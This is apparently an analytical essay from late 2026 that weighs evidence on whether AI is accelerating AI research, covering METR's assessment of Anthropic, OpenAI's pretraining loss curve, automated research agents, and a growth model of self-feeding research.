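Agents do much better when they are given a well-defined problem and get results quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that make a model less deceptive, less prone to flattery or harder to misuse. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and public benchmarks supplied the scores. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that wrote the open-ended papers the NeurIPS authors rejected, so the type of task probably matters at least as much as the model.

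*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general lack of research judgment in AI models. To separate judgment from programming skill, Sherburn had each model design experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. The study compared the models with the best human expert on each of eight research problems, with a limit of 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, needing about 43% as much compute for its experiments to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

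Sherburn finds that this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Both findings can be right, because if an expert uses half the compute budget to gain the last few points, a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's score with half the compute.

TasteVal does not test how agents choose problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer, comparing more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that people later published in the same fields. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions people pursued but much worse at finding the concrete approaches. However, this measures agreement with other researchers, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count against the agent.

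### The comparison with mathematics

AI's record on problems that generations of mathematicians had worked on is strong evidence that these systems can have new ideas. In November 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Earlier that year, Alpöge and Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI's Astra had constructed a non-sofic group. Whether such groups exist had been a major open question.

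METR's August note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), compares rates of discovery in three areas to examine whether such results were part of a general acceleration. The rise is sharpest in computer security. In mathematics it looks real but is hard to measure, because the number of papers doesn't show how many important results there were.

| Public record | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
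| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a data transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers per month | 368 on average | 743 in July |

METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms. It looked at seven long-running records of progress, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the speed of Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and similar problems. AI had contributed to two of the seven, but none showed a change like those in security or mathematics. Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year.

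One reason for the difference is that computers can check mathematical results quickly and with certainty. To confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a computer only has to calculate one determinant and show that two different inputs give the same output. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An AI system can therefore try a million arguments and keep only the one that passes, which will be correct. That argument also stays correct, whereas a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

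Experiments on training methods don't give such certain results. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points between identical runs, it takes about 12 runs of each method to tell a real 1-point gain from luck, so a budget of 125 runs would be enough to test nine new ideas against the old method. A gain as large as SDPO's should be visible after one run of each method, so noise doesn't explain why the agents missed it. But noise does make it hard to reach a large improvement through a series of small ones, because the agents can't tell which early changes helped.

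Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, since many of METR's algorithm records also have quick automatic tests. METR calls the lack of acceleration in these records a puzzle. People may have spent much less on AI searches in those areas than on looking for vulnerabilities, or the problems may be harder for language models. Secrecy is another possible explanation, especially for AI research. A laboratory that finds a better way to train models has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas a mathematician gains by publishing a proof.

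## How far AI has sped up research at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how it develops its models, which outsiders usually can't see at a leading laboratory. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving Claude's abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

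This is the best-documented case of AI speeding up the development of general models, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, and a change in training methods might explain a good part of the speed-up.

### What METR saw

The assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for training. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, staff surveys and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

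Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its employees. A model can help with research inside the company before the public knows it exists, so release dates are a poor guide to when that help began.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster. METR could disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgment of that evidence. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen it were unsure how to put it together.

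### Fitting the trend

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to an explainer titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect a change of pace, analysts fit two straight lines that meet at a break date T:

before T: score = a + b × t

after T: score = a + b × t + c × (t − T)

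Here t is time in years, b is the old yearly gain, and c is the extra yearly gain since the break. The speed-up is (b + c)/b. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) gives the later slope in METR's graph, b + c, as about 29 points a year. With a speed-up of 1.9, the earlier slope, b, would have been about 15 points a year.

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
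| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose one model solves easy tasks, the next solves medium ones and a third solves hard ones. Whether the second improvement is bigger than the first depends on how far apart medium and hard tasks are on the scale, which depends partly on that assumption. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

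METR offers two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

This kind of fit can also make a single jump look like a lasting change. Suppose Anthropic kept gaining 15 points a year, but one unusually large model added a one-time 7 points. Six months after the break, the total gain would be 14.5 points, the same as a lasting rate of 29 points a year would give. After a year, the totals would be 22 and 29 points, and the difference would start to show.

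Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger family of models, could have caused such a jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone fit a jump at Mythos with no change in slope afterwards. METR found a lasting change more plausible in light of newer unreleased models, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

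The data are also consistent with both a jump and a change in slope. When dprkay redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 to 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay made these fits quickly with an AI assistant and gave no error ranges. dprkay suspects that the speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which would make the true trend a curve. In its work on acceleration, Epoch AI compares straight and bent lines with curves that steepen continuously, but Anthropic's record since October 2025 is too short to distinguish them reliably.

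The faster pace seems to have continued after METR left. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and mentioned an unreleased model. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that this model's AECI is 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. At 29 points a year, that gap is about three months of progress.

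### Why METR ruled out compute

METR saw the company's figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. More training compute makes models better, but steady growth in compute was already part of the old trend, so compute could steepen the line only if it started growing faster. If tripling the compute adds 6 points, for example, tripling it every year adds 6 points a year both before and after the break.

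The remaining explanations include better training methods, better data, more researchers and more help from AI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research is greater compute efficiency, meaning more capability from the same amount of computation.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be multiplying Anthropic's progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

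Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speedup in research is due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, which doesn't fit well with a constant, faster rate since then. Either those factors became less important as AI's help grew, or progress has been speeding up throughout the year and the straight line doesn't show it.

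### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's public estimate in its August risk report was slightly lower than METR's later one. The company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

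METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so "not yet by a factor of 2" sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

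Other figures from Anthropic are much larger:

| Measure | Period | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimates of their own output (median) | March 2026 | 4 |
| Merged code per person per day | April to June 2026 | 8 |
| Staff's estimates of their own speed (average) | October 2026 | 12 |
| METR's estimate of the pace of model improvement | October 2026 | About 2 |

The factor of 12 comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier staff surveys and objected to its sample size and to the wording and coarseness of its questions.

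People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) said in February that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but a newer trial gave only very weak evidence of how much. Lower pay had changed who took part, and METR couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on tasks when they ran several agents at once.

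Anthropic has also published data on how far Claude has taken over its research. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from these data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. This implies people were still leading most of it in late 2026. That fits METR's findings, which mostly describe AI helping people, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training.

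### From eight times the code to faster research

The figure for merged code comes from Anthropic's 2026 essay on AI that builds itself, which compares the amount merged per person with the average for 2021 to 2024. It was 2.5 times that average in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what this might mean for the speed of research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

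Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Kwa starts with a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

research = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If a researcher produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, her research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

Kwa argues that work other than coding is not a strict bottleneck, because if it were, the amount of code would not have risen eightfold. Suppose every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, and a researcher splits her day evenly between the two. If coding became instantaneous, she could spend the whole day on other work and complete twice as many projects. She would need only twice as much code, so she would have no reason to write eight times as much.

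To cover less extreme cases, Kwa uses a more general formula:

speed-up = [0.5 × g^(σ − 1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ − 1))

Here g is how many times faster she codes, and σ measures how easily code can replace other work. At σ = 0 it can't replace it at all, and as σ approaches 1 the result approaches the Cobb-Douglas one. For each σ, Kwa finds the coding speed that would lead her to write eight times as much code:

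| σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Time spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At σ = 0.5, she codes 23.3 times as fast but cuts coding from 50% of her time to 17%. Her code output is therefore 23.3 × 17/50, or about 8, times the old level, and she spends the saved time on other work.

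The research speed-up hardly changes across the table, partly by luck, because the effect of σ almost cancels out when code output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4). Kwa also considers the case where AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, which lowers the result to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The extra code may be less valuable than the old code, but the argument assumes they are equally valuable. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers produced between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Developers may also write code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as code for an elaborate chart to check one result. Some of Anthropic's code also goes into products and may not help research.

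If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is barely useful, the real increase in code is 8/3, or about 2.7 times. The research speed-up is then only √2.7, or 1.6. Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times, because AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began. His calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the speed-up would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

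Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. That is believable, but it depends on how much of the new code is useful, which he couldn't measure, so the formulas make the estimate look better supported than it is.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling labour

Researchers who work twice as fast still have to share the same chips. They can prepare twice as many experiments, but some of those experiments will have to wait or run on a smaller scale. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt to account for this:

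progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, doubling every researcher's speed multiplies progress by about 1.46 (2^0.55). Doubling progress requires making every researcher about 3.5 times as fast (2^(1/0.55)).

| Research labour | Overall progress |
|---|---|
| 2× | 1.46× |
| 2.5× | 1.66× |
| 3.5× | 2× |
| 12× | 3.9× |

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 therefore implies that AI makes overall progress about 1.66 times as fast, close to the factor of 1.7 that follows from METR's guess about AI's share. The agreement is encouraging but may be a coincidence, because Kwa's figure is for spring and METR's is for October, and the exponents in the formula are rough guesses. The staff polls are much harder to reconcile with METR's estimate, since progress should have been nearly four times as fast if everyone worked 12 times as fast.

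Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

OpenAI's data may show the effect of a compute shortage. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) points out that code per contributor at OpenAI has risen about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's agents are nearly as good as Anthropic's and should be speeding up its researchers by a similar amount. The objection is reasonable, but a count of experiments doesn't measure their size or quality. A researcher who uses an agent to discard ten bad ideas before running one good experiment makes more progress without running more experiments.

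METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's pattern also appears at Anthropic.

### The rival explanation: reasoning training

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*: Anthropic may simply have gone through the same change in training methods as OpenAI, about a year later.

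The best ECI score among all developers began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That was roughly when developers began to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their progress also became about twice as fast, but in late 2025, and has looked roughly linear since, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

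Each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. If AI agents were behind the second acceleration, we might expect OpenAI to have sped up again too, to about four times its original pace. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't good enough then.

Reinforcement learning can produce gains of this size. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster.

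The timing is less convincing. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could reason at length, in February 2025, eight months before the break. For nostalgebraist's account to hold, Anthropic must have expanded this kind of training well after first using it. That is possible, and METR saw reinforcement learning figures that could help settle the question, but those figures aren't public.

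The two explanations make different predictions:

| Evidence | If reasoning training arrived late | If AI is speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI in 2027 | Rises in a straight line or slows down | Rises faster as better models join the research |
| OpenAI's ECI | No second acceleration | A second acceleration |
| Progress in pretraining | Little change | Also speeds up |

Progress in pretraining is the most useful of these, because reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can't directly lower pretraining loss. Anthropic could also list the changes that made its recent models better, record who proposed each one, and estimate how long it would have taken without AI. A controlled experiment would be better still. The company could randomly assign some projects to teams that use only a year-old model and others to teams that use the latest one, then compare their progress.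 METR's difficulties with its own trials suggest that few researchers would volunteer to use the older model.

Both explanations could be partly right, since AI agents can write the practice problems and automatic graders that reinforcement learning needs. nostalgebraist's explanation seems to account for the progress in late 2025 at least as well as AI assistance does, and METR also thinks other factors mattered a lot then. But nostalgebraist's explanation will become much less convincing if Anthropic's progress keeps accelerating through 2027.

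### What the measured tasks leave out

METR's factor of two applies to tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade, where reinforcement learning works best. Anthropic could therefore be improving Claude's programming twice as fast while Claude's judgment about what to research improves more slowly, and AECI would mostly measure the programming. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI helped it mostly with carrying out engineering work and less with research judgment.

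OpenAI's data suggest that progress on real work can lag behind progress on benchmarks. Naam found that the length of internal tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from ECI predicted.

Even for well-specified tasks, Anthropic is running out of tests that are hard enough. In its August 2026 risk report, the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because Claude had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, lists this among the main changes since the previous report.

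## The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. The loss had fallen slowly for more than three years, and in early 2026 it began to fall about seven times faster. OpenAI must have changed how it builds its base models, which are the models at the end of pretraining. Reinforcement learning can't have caused the faster fall, because it comes after pretraining.

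Companies rarely publish such figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the record in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki accepted that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but thought the need for shared safety standards mattered more.

### From a loss to a probability

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Suppose this code contains the line `return total / count`, and a model gives its four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.07 and 0.9. The slash surprised it. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

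(0.69 + 0.22 + 2.66 + 0.11) / 4 = 0.92

Since e^(−0.92) is 0.40, the model did as well as one that gives every correct token a probability of 40%. If a better model gave the slash a probability of 14% and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to 0.75.

This is about the size of the improvement since GPT-4. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent, so the last column gives the size a million tokens of code could be compressed to using each model's predictions.

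| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | A million tokens, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 179 kilobytes |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 164 kilobytes |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 137 kilobytes |
| Middle of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.69 | 50% | 124 kilobytes |

The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the increase from 40% to 47% makes a function of 100 tokens about three million times more probable under the third model than under GPT-4.

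### The bend in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitting two straight lines that meet at a break date, as METR had done with Anthropic's capability index. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 between one model and its successor would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

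The ratio exaggerates how unusual 2026 was, because the first line includes a long stall. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Before the stall, the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That is at least 0.06 a year, so progress in 2026 was at most about two and a half times as fast. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but this comparison is fairer because OpenAI was scaling up its pretraining at the time.

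Part of the stall could be a measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. This could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it couldn't produce a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

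The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape of the graph is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI does acknowledge that its set of unseen code is small. The small size matters less than usual because every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult file affects all their results.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

Researchers have found that pretraining loss usually follows a curve of this form:

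loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since some things, such as the name a programmer will give a variable, can't be predicted with certainty. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Every tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the loss above E, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

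OpenAI's real curve isn't public. With invented values of 0.5 for E and 0.15 for α, and a starting loss of 0.90, it would look like this:

| Effective compute | Loss | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.90 | – |
| 10× | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 100× | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 1,000× | 0.64 | 0.06 |

If a company multiplied its effective compute by ten every year, its loss would fall by less each year. For the loss to fall faster, effective compute has to grow by a larger factor than before. On this curve, lowering the loss by 0.022 in a year takes 1.5 times the effective compute, and lowering it by 0.156 takes 27 times.

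The slow years are as strange as the fast ones, because on the example curve OpenAI's base models spent three years improving more slowly than better algorithms alone would predict. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to reach a given performance every eight months, which multiplies effective compute by 2.8 a year without new chips. A smaller α would make the slow years look more normal but the fast period absurd. With α at 0.05, the slow years would need 3.1 times the effective compute per year and the fast period about 20,000 times.

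### Two years of saved-up research

The simplest explanation for both the stall and the fall is that OpenAI stopped scaling up pretraining for a while and then started again. gw (2026) makes this argument in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on METR's analysis, and writes that it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's researchers kept finding better methods during that time, but the improvements could not show up in the loss of a large model until the company trained one.

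That model was code-named Spud. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a memo in which Altman told staff that Spud's pretraining was complete. The memo dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. The podcast CoRecursive quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Spud a new base model with "maybe two years' worth of research that is coming to fruition".

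Ordinary human research, released all at once, could also explain the size of the fall. Nine months at METR's faster rate add up to a fall of about 0.12, which takes ten times the effective compute on the example curve. Two years of better algorithms at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated would supply a factor of eight, so OpenAI would need only 1.25 times as much actual compute to account for the rest. These numbers depend on invented constants.

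Some of the saved-up methods may also have helped more at larger scale, as the transformer did. A company that had tested such methods only in small experiments would get most of the benefit when it resumed large runs.

gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. That seems right. OpenAI's own president described the backlog months before anyone outside saw the loss figures.

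### More compute and better data

OpenAI also had more chips. The company says its available compute has grown a lot since 2025, and it shut down its video app Sora partly to free capacity for Spud. gw's account also includes this. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves time for several overlapping runs, each bigger than the last, on chips OpenAI had not been using for pretraining.

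Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of time. If extra compute explains the whole fall in loss, all 13 models should lie on a single smooth curve, whereas better methods should put the newer models below it. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures.

Other companies' results suggest that better methods account for a good part of the fall. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He says Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.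 That limit is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

Better data may also have contributed. In small experiments, Patel and Han found that better data improved benchmark scores more than better model recipes did, although they couldn't compare their models' losses. The data is especially suspect in OpenAI's case because the test consists entirely of code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that improve pretraining. Raising that share would lower the loss on OpenAI's code even if the model became no better at predicting a history book. The unseen files could also resemble other OpenAI code in the training data, since programmers at one company share libraries and habits. If OpenAI also published the loss on ordinary prose, readers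 could see how much of the fall is specific to code.

### The automated research intern

Of the possible explanations for the fall, AI-assisted research matters most for self-improvement, and OpenAI has published more than most companies about how its researchers use AI. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

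OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day that people worked. A researcher can reach that figure by keeping four agents running for a little over six hours, even if the agents achieve nothing. This ratio therefore measures how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and not how many researchers the agents could replace.

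The agents mainly write code, fix technical problems and monitor training runs. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

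Success rates are better evidence than usage. They generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which may have removed some of the messiest work.

A second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI followed on 18 November. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) describes its results as very uneven. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

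OpenAI's name for the system seems fair, since human interns also need steering. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says in The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. But none of this shows how much of the fall in loss came from agents.

The timing suggests that agents contributed little to the start of the fall. In January, the median researcher used them only modestly, and until June agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. Spud had finished pretraining by about March, so people must have done most of the research behind it in 2024 and 2025. Agents could have contributed much more to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

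Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he evidently doesn't think it came in 2026.

The next few base models should help to separate the explanations:

| Main cause of the fall | What to expect from the next models |
|---|---|
| Saved-up research | The fall slows once OpenAI has used up the backlog, though probably not to the pace of the stall |
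| More compute | Each further fall of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute, and the pace drops when spare chips run out |
| Better data | Loss on code falls faster than loss on other text if the mix is responsible, and gains shrink as good data runs short |
| AI-assisted research | Loss keeps falling at least as fast without faster growth in compute, and the pace picks up as better agents join the work |

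Cotra and colleagues left out of their fit an internal OpenAI model that has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. The loss was therefore still falling in November, but all four explanations allow for one more good model. If the loss fell at the same pace for a second year, a backlog would be a much less plausible explanation.

### Gains that the loss misses

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for limits on AI development, partly because it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

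GPT-4o and o3, the pair that Lorica compared, have similar losses, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. That is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the Epoch index. The loss alone therefore shows almost none of the progress OpenAI made between 2023 and 2025, when it was teaching its models to reason.

The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but ECI and a second capability index, MCI, did not. METR proposed a reason in a short research note on 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, so a model built on a much better base model could score only a little higher if it gained less from the extra tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis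 and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

A simpler possibility is that larger gains from better base models made up for smaller gains from reasoning training. Suppose OpenAI's models gained 15 points on the capability index in 2025, 13 from reasoning training and 2 from better base models. If reasoning training added 6 points in 2026 and better base models added 9, the total would again be 15. Pretraining loss would fall faster, but the capability index would keep rising at the same rate.

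Either way, the steady index counts against the idea that AI had already made all of OpenAI's research much faster in 2026, because agents that sped up the whole process should have changed both trends. Agents may still have sped up pretraining research in particular, or kept OpenAI from falling below its old trend.

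## Whether the gains compound

METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't show whether the speed-up is a one-off or will compound. Economists distinguish the two with a simple model of research, and most people who argue about an intelligence explosion use some version of it.

### A model of research that feeds itself

Let A be the level of a laboratory's software, meaning how much it can get out of a fixed set of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can train an equally good model in half the time or run twice as many copies of it. In the model, software improves at this rate:

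growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

E is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.6, it multiplies the rate by only 2^0.6, or about 1.52, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same effort improves software only 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, times as fast once the software is twice as good.

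While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Suppose AI systems take over all of it. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in step with A, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it is smaller, each takes more. The usual measure is the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes how growth can become explosive when r is above one but gradually slows when r is below one even if AI does the research.

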